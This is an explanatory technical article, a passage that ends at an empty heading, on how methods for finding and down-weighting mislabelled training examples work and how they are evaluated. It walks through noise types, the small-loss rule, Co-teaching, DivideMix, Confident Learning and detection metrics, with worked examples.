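# Finding and down-weighting mislabelled examples in fine-tuning: how the methods are tested and where they fail

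## Wrong labels, suspicion scores and what a test measures

Fine-tuning means taking a machine-learning model already trained on a large, general body of data and training it further on a smaller dataset built for a particular task. A company might take a language model trained on web text and fine-tune it on ten thousand customer messages, each with a label such as "complaint" or "refund request". The label can also be a written answer to a question, or a record of which of two answers a person preferred. Some of these labels are wrong, and few organisations can check every row by hand. Researchers have built many methods that give each training example a suspicion score, which is higher when the label looks more likely to be wrong, and then drop the suspect examples or give them less weight in training.

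### How a label acts on a model

For each input, a classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss measures how badly this output fits the label. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. The loss is 0.41 if the label is the first class and 2.41 if it is the third. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, in many small steps that lower the average loss, and the gradient gives the direction of each step.

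Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the logit of an example's labelled class has size one minus the model's probability for that class. In the case above, this is 0.33 if the label is the first class and 0.91 if it is the third. If the first class is correct, mislabelling the example as the third makes this gradient nearly three times as large.

Loss and the logit margin both measure how far a model and a label disagree. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) defines the logit margin as the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the assigned class. A positive margin means that some other class scores higher than the label. The margin is −1 for the first label in the example and +2 for the third.

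Language models fit the same scheme. Their classes are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss on a written answer is the average of the losses on its tokens.

### Where wrong labels come from

A mislabelled example is one whose given label, answer or preference differs from the correct one. Human annotators produce many of them. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a benchmark for label-error detectors, notes that experts make mistakes and that some crowd workers game the system to earn more. Web scraping also produces wrong labels, because a program collects photographs and labels each one with the search term that found it, and the search engine is sometimes wrong. A hand-written labelling rule, such as "any message containing the word refund is a refund request", labels thousands of rows at once and repeats the same mistake on every row it doesn't fit.

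Language models now write labels too. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) reports that their annotations are similar in quality to those from traditional methods, or better. Matching traditional methods does not make them error-free, since the paper also found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of the examples in existing datasets.

A label can also be accurate but record something other than what the model is meant to predict. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026) examined such a case in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*. In their dataset of 870,514 apps, an app is labelled "removed" if it had disappeared from the store by a second observation. The model is supposed to predict removal for breaking the store's rules, but a harmless game withdrawn by its developer gets the same label as a spam app that Google took down.

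The noise rate, the share of training examples that are mislabelled, varies widely. Pickler and colleagues list 18.5% for Food-101N, a set of food photographs, and 38% for Clothing1M, a million pictures of clothes. For CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs each labelled by three annotators, the rate is 9% or 40%, depending on how one combines the three labels.

The meaning of "correct" is not always clear. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) considers an input that belongs to one class with 99% probability and to another with 1%. If the given label is the rarer class, is it an error? The paper adopts the convention that an example is mislabelled when the true probability of its label falls below a chosen value. Simulated errors avoid most of this difficulty because researchers know which labels they changed.

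### Random, paired and instance-dependent errors

Researchers describe labelling errors with a noise transition matrix. In the convention of *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that an example of true class *i* carries the label *j*. Each row therefore adds up to 1. (George and colleagues swap rows and columns.)

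Symmetric noise replaces a label by any other label with equal probability. With a noise rate $\eta$ and $K$ classes, the diagonal entries are $1-\eta$ and all the others are $\eta/(K-1)$. For four classes and a noise rate of 30%:

| True class | Label: cat | Label: dog | Label: car | Label: lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
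| lorry | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Under paired noise, all the errors in a class go to one particular other class. The noise rate here is again 30%:

| True class | Label: cat | Label: dog | Label: car | Label: lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| lorry | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

To simulate errors, a researcher starts with trusted labels, finds the row for each example's true class and draws a new label using the probabilities in that row. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025), which proposes a detector of wrong labels, describes this procedure in its appendix.

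The two matrices have the same noise rate, but paired noise gives the correct label a smaller lead. Among pictures of cats, symmetric noise leaves the label "cat" seven times as common as any single wrong label, while paired noise leaves it ahead of "dog" by only seven to three. At a noise rate of 50%, "cat" would still be three times as common as each wrong label under symmetric noise. Under paired noise it would tie with "dog", and more data would not break the tie. Paired noise also produces more plausible wrong labels, which is the reason *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) gives for ranking it as the harder kind.

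Noise rates from different studies are not always comparable. In their uniform-noise experiments, George and colleagues gave each example a 30% chance of having its label redrawn at random from all the classes, including the true one. On a two-class dataset, half of those draws return the correct label, so only about 15% of the labels end up wrong.

Real annotators mislabel some members of a class more often than others. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that hard, ambiguous or degraded inputs are more likely to receive a wrong label. Suppose that 90% of negative product reviews are plainly worded and annotators mislabel 2% of them, while the other 10% are sarcastic and annotators mislabel 42%. The matrix entry for "negative review labelled positive" is then 6%, which matches neither group's error rate. Describing such instance-dependent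 noise requires a separate row of probabilities for each example, which makes the matrix a function of the input. A dataset usually has only one label per example, so estimating those rows requires further assumptions.

Other examples belong to none of the permitted classes, such as a photograph of a horse in the dataset above. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) lists this as open-set noise.

Paired and instance-dependent errors are structured noise, meaning they follow a pattern that a model can learn along with the task. How much this structure hurts detection depends on the detector and on exactly how the errors are generated. Goswami and colleagues ran four detectors on 17 datasets and found that asymmetric errors, which favour certain wrong classes, were about as easy to detect as uniform ones. Instance-dependent errors were harder to detect. George and colleagues used 19 text and tabular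 datasets to compare uniform errors with those made by imperfect labelling rules on the same examples. Filtering mostly worked less well on the errors from labelling rules, and a method's result on uniform errors showed no clear correlation with its result on these realistic ones.

### From suspicion score to training

Most methods follow the same steps. A model, trained on the suspect data or taken from elsewhere, is used to give every example a suspicion score. A threshold then splits the examples into accepted and suspect, or a formula converts the scores into weights, and the final model is trained on the result. George and colleagues divide the scoring step into four choices: which model to use, which quantity to measure (the loss, the margin, a gradient), whether to measure it across several models or at several points in training, and how to combine the measurements. Some methods do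 everything in a single training run. The small-loss rule, for instance, treats examples with low loss under the model being trained as correctly labelled and trains only on those. Other methods use a separate reference model or a trusted holdout set to assess each example.

What to do with a suspect example is a separate decision. One can delete it, keep the input and ignore the label, send it to a person for relabelling, or reduce its weight. The weighted loss covers both deletion and reduced weight:

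$$L(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example *i* when the model has parameters $\theta$, and $w_i \ge 0$ is that example's weight. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary average loss. If some weights are 0 and the rest are 1, the examples with weight 0 add nothing to the gradient, so the result is the same as training without them. Sample selection is therefore mathematically a special case of reweighting, although surveys such as Wu's *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) list the two as separate families. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state this reduction in *DataFlex*, which describes a software framework for controlling the data that language models train on.

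Suppose four examples have losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 3.1, and the last is suspected of being mislabelled. With equal weights, the average loss is 1.0 and the suspect example supplies 78% of the total. With a weight of 0.1 it supplies about 26%, and with a weight of 0 it supplies nothing. The intermediate weight keeps some of the example's influence in case its label is right.

Liang and colleagues point out that selecting examples before a batch can save the computation on those excluded, whereas reweighting must process every example at least far enough to compute its loss. *DataFlex* describes how Daouda Sow and colleagues train language models by giving larger weights to examples with higher loss, the reverse of what one would do about wrong labels. A high loss can mean either that the example contains an error or that the model has yet to learn it.

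### Testing whether a detector finds the errors

Goswami and colleagues group the evaluations in this field by which of two hypotheses they test. The first is that a method accurately identifies mislabelled training examples. The second is that cleaning the training labels improves the final model's performance on test data.

Testing the detector directly requires knowing which labels are wrong. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 rows, of which 1,000 are mislabelled, and a detector flags 800 of those 1,000. Its recall, the share of mislabelled rows it flags, is 80%, and its false negative rate, the share it misses, is 20%. It also flags 450 of the 9,000 correct rows, a false positive rate of 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged rows that are actually mislabelled, is 800 out of 1,250, or 64%. Deleting the flagged rows would remove 450 correct ones and leave 8,750 rows, of which 200, or 2.3%,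 are still mislabelled.

The same detector looks very different at other noise rates:

| Noise rate | Rows flagged | Correct rows among them | Precision | Wrong rows left after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,500 | 300 | 91% | 12.3% |
| 10% | 1,250 | 450 | 64% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 575 | 495 | 14% | 0.2% |

Recall and the false positive rate are the same in every row of the table. Precision falls as the noise rate falls, because correct examples, each with a small chance of being flagged, increasingly outnumber the errors. At a noise rate of 1%, they outnumber the errors by 99 to 1, and deleting the flagged rows removes about six correct rows for every error. Published precision can therefore be higher than a carefully made dataset would give, because researchers often inject far more errors than such a dataset contains. Goswami and colleagues criticise studies that corrupt more than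 half of the labels, in some cases 80%.

The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that correctly labelled examples tend to have higher scores than mislabelled ones. Because the AUC depends only on recall and the false positive rate across thresholds, it does not reflect the fall in precision at low noise rates.

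Pickler and colleagues instead flag exactly as many examples as are mislabelled, which makes precision and recall equal, and report the false negative rate. If experts then relabelled every flagged example perfectly, that rate would be the share of the original errors still in the data. This method compares detectors fairly, but a user with a real dataset seldom knows how many labels are wrong, and so how many examples to flag.

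Testing a detector requires knowing which labels are wrong, which is hard to establish. Researchers can easily inject errors and know exactly where they are, but the original dataset may have errors of its own, and a detector that finds one of those is scored as raising a false alarm. Experts can instead review the flagged examples. This measures precision on real errors but not recall, because the experts do not see the errors that the detector missed.

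### Testing whether the trained model improves

Better detection of wrong labels should produce a better model, and sometimes it does. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.98 between detection performance and final accuracy after cleaning, while George and colleagues found only a mild correlation. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the 0.98 is a correlation between averages, which smooth out the differences between datasets. George and colleagues plotted each pairing of a detector with a dataset separately, so their result is more relevant to someone cleaning a single dataset.

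The link is weak partly because models tolerate some wrong labels. In experiments by Goswami and colleagues, models trained on data cleaned with three of the four detectors did not differ significantly from models trained without cleaning. The differences between detectors were also smaller when they were compared by their effect on the final model.

It also matters which correct examples a detector discards. They are rarely spread evenly over the data, because unusual examples are hard to learn and so resemble errors. If they were spread evenly, losing the 450 good rows in the worked example would matter little. George and colleagues found that detectors tend to remove a larger share of the minority class, which leaves the training set less balanced. Two detectors with identical precision and recall can therefore produce quite different models.

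A method can be good at finding harmful examples but poor at recognising helpful ones, or the reverse. *OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven methods that assign each training example a value. Data-OOB, which checks each label against the predictions of models that did not train on that example, was the best at finding flipped labels. The team then deleted the examples with the highest values first, which should damage the model quickly if the values are sound. On this test Data-OOB often did worse than random values. AME, which estimates how much an example adds to models trained on random subsets, was strong at picking out the most helpful examples but no better than chance at finding flipped labels.

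A better model also doesn't prove that the detector works. Filtering can help because the remaining examples are more typical or because it happens to balance the classes. Goswami and colleagues even found that adding label noise improved the final model in some cases, apparently by preventing overfitting. Comparing filtering with random deletion of the same number of examples helps rule out some of these explanations.

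The Google Play study shows how much the two tests can differ. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues ran three detectors, which agreed on 7,598 suspect apps, and used two malware scanners as an independent check. Among removed apps that both scanners judged risky, suspects appeared at as little as 0.43 times the expected rate, which is consistent with many of them being mislabelled. The scanner results did not support this for apps still in the store. A model trained only on suspects reached an AUC of 0.25 at predicting removal. This is weaker evidence of wrong labels, because two of the three detectors select apps whose labels contradict the general pattern, which would by itself partly reverse the model's predictions.

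Yet deleting the suspect apps never helped. Deleting the 5,288 in the training set changed the removal model's AUC from 0.7908 to 0.7899. Deleting all 185,451 training apps flagged by one of the three detectors lowered it to 0.7681, the largest drop for any detector. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues conclude that the flagged apps carry useful signal for the task. But the test set has the same defect as the training set, because its labels also record whether an app disappeared and not why. A model that had become better at recognising rule-breaking would be penalised for every harmless app that its developer withdrew, so this test could not have shown the improvement that the cleaning was meant to produce.

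## The small-loss rule on images with random, paired and human errors

The small-loss rule, which trusts the labels of low-loss examples, works only if networks fit correct labels before wrong ones. Suppose a photo dataset has ten classes and 50% symmetric noise. Of every 100 pictures of cats, about 50 carry the label "cat" and five or six carry each of the other nine labels. The pictures look alike, so a training step that raises the "cat" score on one of them tends to raise it on the others. The 50 correct labels push the parameters in the same direction, while the wrong ones push in nine different directions. To fit a wrong label, the network has to learn some detail that distinguishes that picture from the other cats, which takes longer.

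The effect is visible in the accuracy on correctly labelled test images, which rises and then falls. In *DivideMix*, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They first redrew half of the labels at random, which made about 45% of all labels wrong. Test accuracy peaked at 79.4% but averaged 57.9% over the last ten epochs (passes through the training data). With 80% of the labels redrawn, the peak was 62.9% and the final average was 26.1%. Once a network has memorised the wrong labels, their losses are low too, so the small-loss rule has to be applied before that happens.

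### Co-teaching and DivideMix

Two methods, one from 2018 and one from 2020, became standard baselines. Both trained their CIFAR-10 networks from scratch.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks with the same architecture but different random starting parameters. Each batch of 128 images goes through both. Each network picks out the images on which its loss is lowest, and the other network trains on that selection. In epoch $T$ the share of the batch that each network keeps is

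$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \cdot \min\left(\frac{T}{10},\, 1\right)$$

where $\tau$ is set to the noise rate. At a noise rate of 45%, the networks keep 77.5% of each batch in the fifth epoch and 55%, about 70 images, from the tenth epoch on.

The exchange is meant to stop mistakes from compounding. If a network trains on the examples it selects, any wrong label among them gets a lower loss and is more likely to be selected again. Two networks with different starting points make partly different mistakes. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, Co-teaching reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for MentorNet, a method in which one network selects for itself, and 48.9% for ordinary training. The second network helped far more with 45% paired noise, where Co-teaching reached 72.6% and MentorNet 58.1%.

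Han and colleagues knew the noise rate because they had injected the errors. They also varied the drop rate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 45% paired noise. Dropping 22.5% of each batch gave an accuracy of 66.7%, dropping 45% gave 87.6%, dropping 56% gave 97.9%, and dropping 67.5% gave 69.5%. The best setting was therefore above the true noise rate, and a user who misjudges that rate can lose about 20 points of accuracy.

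DivideMix estimates the split from the losses instead. After ten epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10, called the warm-up, it computes the loss on every training example and fits two overlapping bell curves to the results (a two-component Gaussian mixture). The probability $w$ that an example belongs to the curve with the lower mean serves as the probability that its label is correct. Below a threshold, usually 0.5, DivideMix discards the label but keeps the image. A semi-supervised method called MixMatch then trains on these images with the networks' own predictions as provisional labels. Above the threshold, the training target is a blend of the given label $y$ and the network's prediction $p$:

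$$\bar{y} = w\,y + (1-w)\,p$$

As in Co-teaching, there are two networks, and each trains on the split computed from the other's losses.

With class-dependent errors, where 40% of labels in some classes were changed to a similar class, the network overfitted during the warm-up and became so confident that most losses were close to zero. The two curves could then no longer separate correct labels from wrong ones. Li and colleagues added a penalty on confident predictions during the warm-up, which spread the losses out. With this penalty, the full method averaged 92.1% accuracy over the last ten epochs, against 72.3% for ordinary training.

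Some of that gain comes from semi-supervised training rather than from finding wrong labels. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) tested a selection method with and without semi-supervised training. With 70% of CIFAR-10 labels redrawn, training on the selected examples alone gave 82.2% accuracy. Adding the rejected images without their labels, through a weighted version of MixMatch, raised this to 91.5%.

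### When correct labels have the lower loss

Gui and colleagues also try to explain why the small-loss rule works. They assume that every image has exactly one true class and that the chance of each wrong label depends only on that class. Let $T_{ij}$ be the entry in row *i* and column *j* of the noise transition matrix.

The first step is to find what an ideal network would learn from the noisy data. Suppose 55% of cat pictures carry the label "cat" and 45% carry "dog". The average cross-entropy on these pictures is

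$$-0.55\,\ln p_{\text{cat}} - 0.45\,\ln p_{\text{dog}}$$

and it is lowest when the network outputs exactly 0.55 and 0.45. In general, the network that minimises the expected loss reproduces the noisy label distribution of each true class. Its loss on an image of class *i* with the label *k* is therefore $-\ln T_{ik}$.

If two images are both labelled *k*, but one truly belongs to class *k* and the other to class *i*, their losses are $-\ln T_{kk}$ and $-\ln T_{ik}$ respectively. The correctly labelled image has the lower loss exactly when $T_{kk} > T_{ik}$.

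| Noise, ten classes | Probability of correct label | Probability of a given wrong label | Loss if correct | Loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% symmetric | 0.50 | 0.056 | 0.69 | 2.89 |
| 45% paired | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 55% paired | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

At 55% paired noise the order reverses, and the small-loss rule selects the errors.

The condition is usually called diagonal dominance, and it has two parts. First, each class's correct label must remain its most frequent label, so that the diagonal entry is the largest in its row. The ideal network classifies every image correctly if and only if this holds. Second, for ranking by loss to work, the diagonal entry must also be the largest in its column. Suppose cats are labelled "cat" 40% of the time and "dog" and "fox" 30% each, while dogs are labelled "dog" 55% of the time and "cat" 45%. The correct label is the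 most frequent one for both animals, but among pictures labelled "cat", the real cats have a higher loss (0.92) than the dogs (0.80).

A real network trained on limited data differs from the ideal one. Gui and colleagues prove that the order of the losses still holds if every output probability differs from the ideal by less than half the gap between $T_{kk}$ and $T_{ik}$. This margin is 0.22 under 50% symmetric noise and 0.05 under 45% paired noise. The errors of a network that has memorised its training set far exceed both margins.

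### Ranking within classes and averaging over epochs

Experiments on CIFAR-10 mostly supported this. Gui and colleagues injected uniform errors, paired errors and "structured" errors between similar-looking classes: trucks labelled as automobiles, birds as aeroplanes, deer as horses, and cats and dogs as each other. Under uniform noise, correct and wrong labels had clearly separate losses even with 60% of the labels redrawn. Under paired noise, correct labels generally had lower losses at 30% and 40%, but at 50% and 60% many wrong labels had the lower losses. Networks trained on more of the data also separated the two groups better, which is expected if more data brings a network closer to the ideal.

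The theorem compares only images with the same given label. Losses on different labels may not be comparable, since some classes are harder to learn and some contain more errors. With 40% structured noise, frogs are never mislabelled, so the ideal network's loss on a correctly labelled frog is 0. Its loss is 0.51 on a correctly labelled cat and 0.92 on a dog labelled "cat". Actual losses scatter around these values, so a single cutoff for the whole dataset keeps nearly all the frogs but discards many correctly labelled cats. Gui and colleagues therefore rank images separately for each given label.

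They also replace the loss at one moment with its average over all epochs. An image's loss can jump from one epoch to the next, because the parameters keep changing, and the average is steadier. The table gives the percentage of selected examples whose labels are correct, with every method selecting the same number:

| Errors | Co-teaching | Average loss | Average loss, ranked within each label |
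|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 50% of labels redrawn | 92.3 | 94.6 | 94.7 |
| Paired, 40% | 81.4 | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Structured, 40% in affected classes | 90.6 | 92.0 | 95.0 |

Averaging helped in all three cases. Ranking within labels helped noticeably only with structured noise, where some classes have many errors and others none. Neither change did much to reduce the difficulty of paired noise, where about 15% of the selected labels were still wrong even though the condition held.

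Selecting class by class can also unbalance the training set, because clean classes contribute more examples. With 40% structured noise, taking every example that seemed reliable gave a final accuracy of 85.7%. Partly capping the larger classes raised it to 90.6%.

This procedure still needs the noise rate of each class, which *Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise* (Patel and Sastry, 2021) does not require. For each label in each batch, its method computes the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities that the network gives to that label. It keeps only the examples whose probability is at least one standard deviation above the mean, so the threshold differs between classes and changes during training.

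### Errors from web search

All of these errors came from a formula, whereas Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, built datasets with real errors at controlled rates. They started from Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models. They collected pictures from Google image search and had three to five people judge whether the search label fitted each one, which gave about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 images. They then set the noise rate between 0% and 80% by replacing that share of the original pictures with web pictures wrongly labelled as the same class.

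The resulting errors differ from symmetric noise in several ways. A wrong picture tends to resemble the class it is filed under, and it often shows something that belongs to none of the classes. The table gives the highest accuracy reached during training on Stanford Cars, averaged over the ten noise rates:

| Training | Errors | Ordinary training | MentorNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Symmetric | 53.8% | 56.8% |
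| From scratch | Web search | 77.7% | 78.9% |
| Fine-tuned | Symmetric | 70.0% | 75.9% |
| Fine-tuned | Web search | 82.4% | 82.6% |

Web errors lowered accuracy much less than symmetric ones, but selecting low-loss examples also recovered less of the lost accuracy. It improved the accuracy of a network fine-tuned with web errors by 0.2 points. Jiang and colleagues saw the same pattern with their method, which combines loss-based weights with blending pairs of images. On Mini-ImageNet at a noise rate of 50%, it improved peak accuracy by 16.3 points for symmetric errors and 2.4 points for web errors.

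Fine-tuning protected the networks against both kinds of error, and better pretrained models generally did better. On Mini-ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning averaged about 82% accuracy with either kind. That figure overstates how well fine-tuning works, and Stanford Cars is a fairer test, because Mini-ImageNet is drawn from ImageNet, the pretraining dataset, and the network had already learned its classes from good labels.

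With web errors, accuracy also fell much less from its peak to the end of training than with symmetric errors, and hardly at all on Stanford Cars. Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks may not learn the general pattern first when the errors come from the web. If so, the assumption behind the small-loss rule fails. But this evidence is indirect, because the fall would also be small if the network memorised the web errors late and they did little harm.

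### Errors from human annotators

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The workers labelled images in sets of ten, for three cents a set and with a limit of two minutes per set. Three different workers labelled each image, and 747 people took part. The researchers treated the original CIFAR-10 labels as correct.

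CIFAR-10N comes in five versions. Three use one worker's label per image and have noise rates of 17% to 18%. A fourth uses majority voting and has a noise rate of 9%. The fifth, called "worst", uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, which raises its noise rate to 40%. No worker or voting scheme made errors at that rate. All three workers were right on 59.8% of the images and unanimous on 60.3%, so on roughly 240 images they all chose the same wrong label. Pickler and colleagues later used these labels to compare detectors.

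Most human errors confused a class with one or a few similar ones, such as truck with automobile, and the rest were spread thinly over the other classes. To test whether the errors also depended on the individual image, Wei and colleagues divided each true class into five clusters of similar images and measured how often each label was given in each cluster. They did the same for simulated errors generated from the same overall transition matrix. The simulated frequencies were nearly the same in every cluster of a class, while the human ones clearly differed. A statistical test gave a p-value of about $10^{-36}$, which overstates the certainty because the test's ten repetitions reused the same images, but the difference is clear without the test.

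On the "worst" human labels, ordinary training reached 77.7% accuracy, 9 points less than with simulated errors from the same matrix. The gap was 2.6 points for Co-teaching+, a successor of Co-teaching, and 0.3 for DivideMix. On CIFAR-100N, a companion dataset with 100 classes, the gap for ordinary training was only 1.2 points, and several methods did slightly better with human errors than with simulated ones. Some of the human "errors" there are debatable. For example, workers often answered "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, which the original dataset labels "flatfish".

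Human errors thus did more harm than simulated ones on CIFAR-10, whereas web errors did less. But Jiang and colleagues compared web errors with symmetric noise, while Wei and colleagues compared human errors with simulated noise that had the same class-to-class confusions.

Networks also became confident in wrong human labels more readily than in simulated ones, which leaves less time for the small-loss rule to work. Gui and colleagues left instance-dependent errors to future work, but their reasoning suggests that the rule can fail on them. An ideal network would reproduce the label probabilities of each image. If 60% of annotators would call a certain blurred cat a dog and the rest would call it a cat, the wrong label "dog" has a loss of 0.51 and the correct label "cat" has a loss of 0.92. The condition can therefore fail for blurred cats even when it holds for cats as a whole.

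### Correct examples with high losses

Rare but correct examples also have high losses, and the small-loss rule makes matters worse: it keeps them out of training, so the network does not learn them and their losses stay high. In Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, the remedy is to give neglected examples a chance. One version of their method ranks examples by

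$$\ell^{*} = \tilde{\mu} - c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4t)}{n}}$$

where $\tilde{\mu}$ is the average of the example's recent losses after removing outliers, $t$ is the number of training steps considered, $n$ is how often the example has been selected, and $c$ does not depend on $n$. The subtracted term is four times as large for an example selected once as for one selected 16 times. An example with a high loss can therefore enter training on trial. If its label is correct, the loss should soon drop, while a wrong label takes longer to fit.

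To test this, Xia and colleagues removed 99% of the training images labelled 0 to 4 from MNIST, leaving these five digits with about 1% of the data, and added class-dependent errors. At a noise rate of 10%, the rare digits made up 0.09% of the examples that Co-teaching selected, less than a tenth of their share of the data. With the new method they made up about 0.6%, and test accuracy was nearly 30 points higher than with the earlier methods. The gain in accuracy is better evidence than the selection figures, which count both correct and incorrect labels.

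The method gained little on balanced data. On CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, the best version reached 73.7% and Co-teaching 73.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The method also needs the noise rate as an input, and its allowance for neglected examples has to stay small because mislabelled examples benefit from it too.

*Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a later method that doesn't require the noise rate. It alternates between excluding all high-loss examples and readmitting them with reduced weight. One of its formulas multiplies an example's gradient by $\epsilon/(\epsilon + L)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ is a constant. With $\epsilon = 2$, an example with a loss of 0.2 has a weight of 0.91 and one with a loss of 3 has a weight of 0.4. Readmission lets rare but correctly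 labelled examples regularly influence the network, along with mislabelled examples that have the same loss.

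## Many detectors compared on the same data: scores, thresholds and temperature

The small-loss rule is only one way to score a label. Separate papers are a poor guide to which way works best, because each uses its own trained networks and measure of success. Pickler and colleagues compared 25 detectors on 12 image and tabular datasets, using the same architecture, training settings and measure of success for every detector on a given dataset. Nearly all the detectors need only the logits a network produces during ordinary training.

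### Three choices behind a suspicion score

The designer of a detector has to decide whether the network may train on the examples it scores. In-sample scoring trains one network on the whole dataset and records its logits during training. Out-of-sample scoring splits the data into several parts and, for each part, trains a network on the others and uses it to score the part left out. This takes several training runs, but the network that scores an example cannot have memorised its label.

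Another choice is how to measure the disagreement between the logits and the label. For an example with the label $y$, cross-entropy and the logit margin are

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\ln p_y, \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y$$

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the label, while the margin compares the label with its strongest rival. Suppose a network with 100 classes assigns a blurred but correctly labelled picture a probability of 0.15 for its label and 0.05 for the strongest rival. For a mislabelled picture, it assigns 0.20 to the label and 0.70 to the true class. Cross-entropy is 1.90 for the correct picture and 1.61 for the mislabelled one, so it wrongly ranks the correct picture as more suspect. The margin is −1.1 for the correct picture and +1.25 for the mislabelled one, so it ranks them correctly. A cruder measure records only whether the network's top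 class differs from the label.

The designer must also decide how to combine the epochs. A detector can use the last epoch alone, which is how Pickler and colleagues classify the selection step of Co-teaching. It can also average a measure over all epochs. AUM (area under the margin), an existing detector, does this with the logit margin. Pickler and colleagues' own proposal averages the probabilities over the $E$ epochs first and then takes the margin between their logarithms:

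$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{t=1}^{E} p_k^{(t)}, \qquad S = \ln \max_{k \neq y} \bar{p}_k - \ln \bar{p}_y$$

This mean-probability margin was one of eight new combinations in the benchmark.

### How Confident Learning counts errors

Confident Learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published in 2021, does not fit this scheme, because its score for one example depends on the rest of the dataset. It works as follows:

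1. Cross-validation gives every example a set of out-of-sample probabilities.
2. For each class $k$, the method averages the probability of $k$ over the $n_k$ examples labelled $k$. The result is that class's threshold, $t_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} p_{i,k}$.
3. An example counts as a confident member of a class if its probability for that class exceeds the threshold. If several classes qualify, the likeliest one wins. If none does, the method leaves the example out of the count.
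4. A table counts the examples by given label and confident class. Wherever the two differ, the method suspects an error.
5. The method scales each row of the table up to the full number of examples with that label.

Suppose 1,000 pictures are labelled "cat". The model confidently classifies 720 of them as cats and 80 as dogs, and makes no confident prediction for the other 200. Dogs make up 10% of the 800 confident predictions, so the method estimates that 100 of the 1,000 pictures show dogs. The "prune by class" variant flags the 100 pictures with the lowest probability of "cat". The "prune by noise rate" variant flags the 100 for which the probability of "dog" exceeds that of "cat" by the most.

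The separate thresholds adjust for the network's lower confidence on harder classes. If its average confidence is 0.9 on pictures labelled "cat" and 0.6 on those labelled "dog", a probability of 0.65 is enough to count a picture as a confident "dog" prediction, but a "cat" prediction needs at least 0.9. Confident Learning also estimates how many labels are wrong, whereas a loss or a margin only ranks the examples.

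### Flagging as many examples as are wrong

Pickler and colleagues score a detector by the share of wrong labels it misses when it flags as many examples as there are wrong labels. With 10,000 examples and a noise rate of 20%, it flags 2,000. If it misses 17.7% of the wrong labels, it catches 1,646 of them, leaves 354 in the data, and flags 354 correct labels by mistake.

Raw miss rates at different noise rates are not comparable, because flagging at random misses 80% of the errors at a noise rate of 20% but only 50% at a noise rate of 50%. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, the mean-probability margin missed 7.2% of the errors at 20% noise and 5.7% at 50% noise. These are 9% and 11% of what random flagging would miss, so relative to chance the method did worse at the higher noise rate.

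A user who has to guess the noise rate can do much worse. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the user flags 10% of the examples, even a perfect detector misses half the errors. If the user flags 30%, at least a third of the flagged labels are correct.

The total of 354 wrong labels assumes perfect relabelling. If an expert gets 5% of the 2,000 wrong, about 100 more wrong labels remain, and the total rises to about 454. Pickler and colleagues argue that such mistakes would affect all detectors proportionally and leave their ranking unchanged, but that holds only if experts are equally accurate on every detector's flags. Experts are most likely to make mistakes on blurred pictures, which some detectors may flag more than others.

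### Random and paired errors

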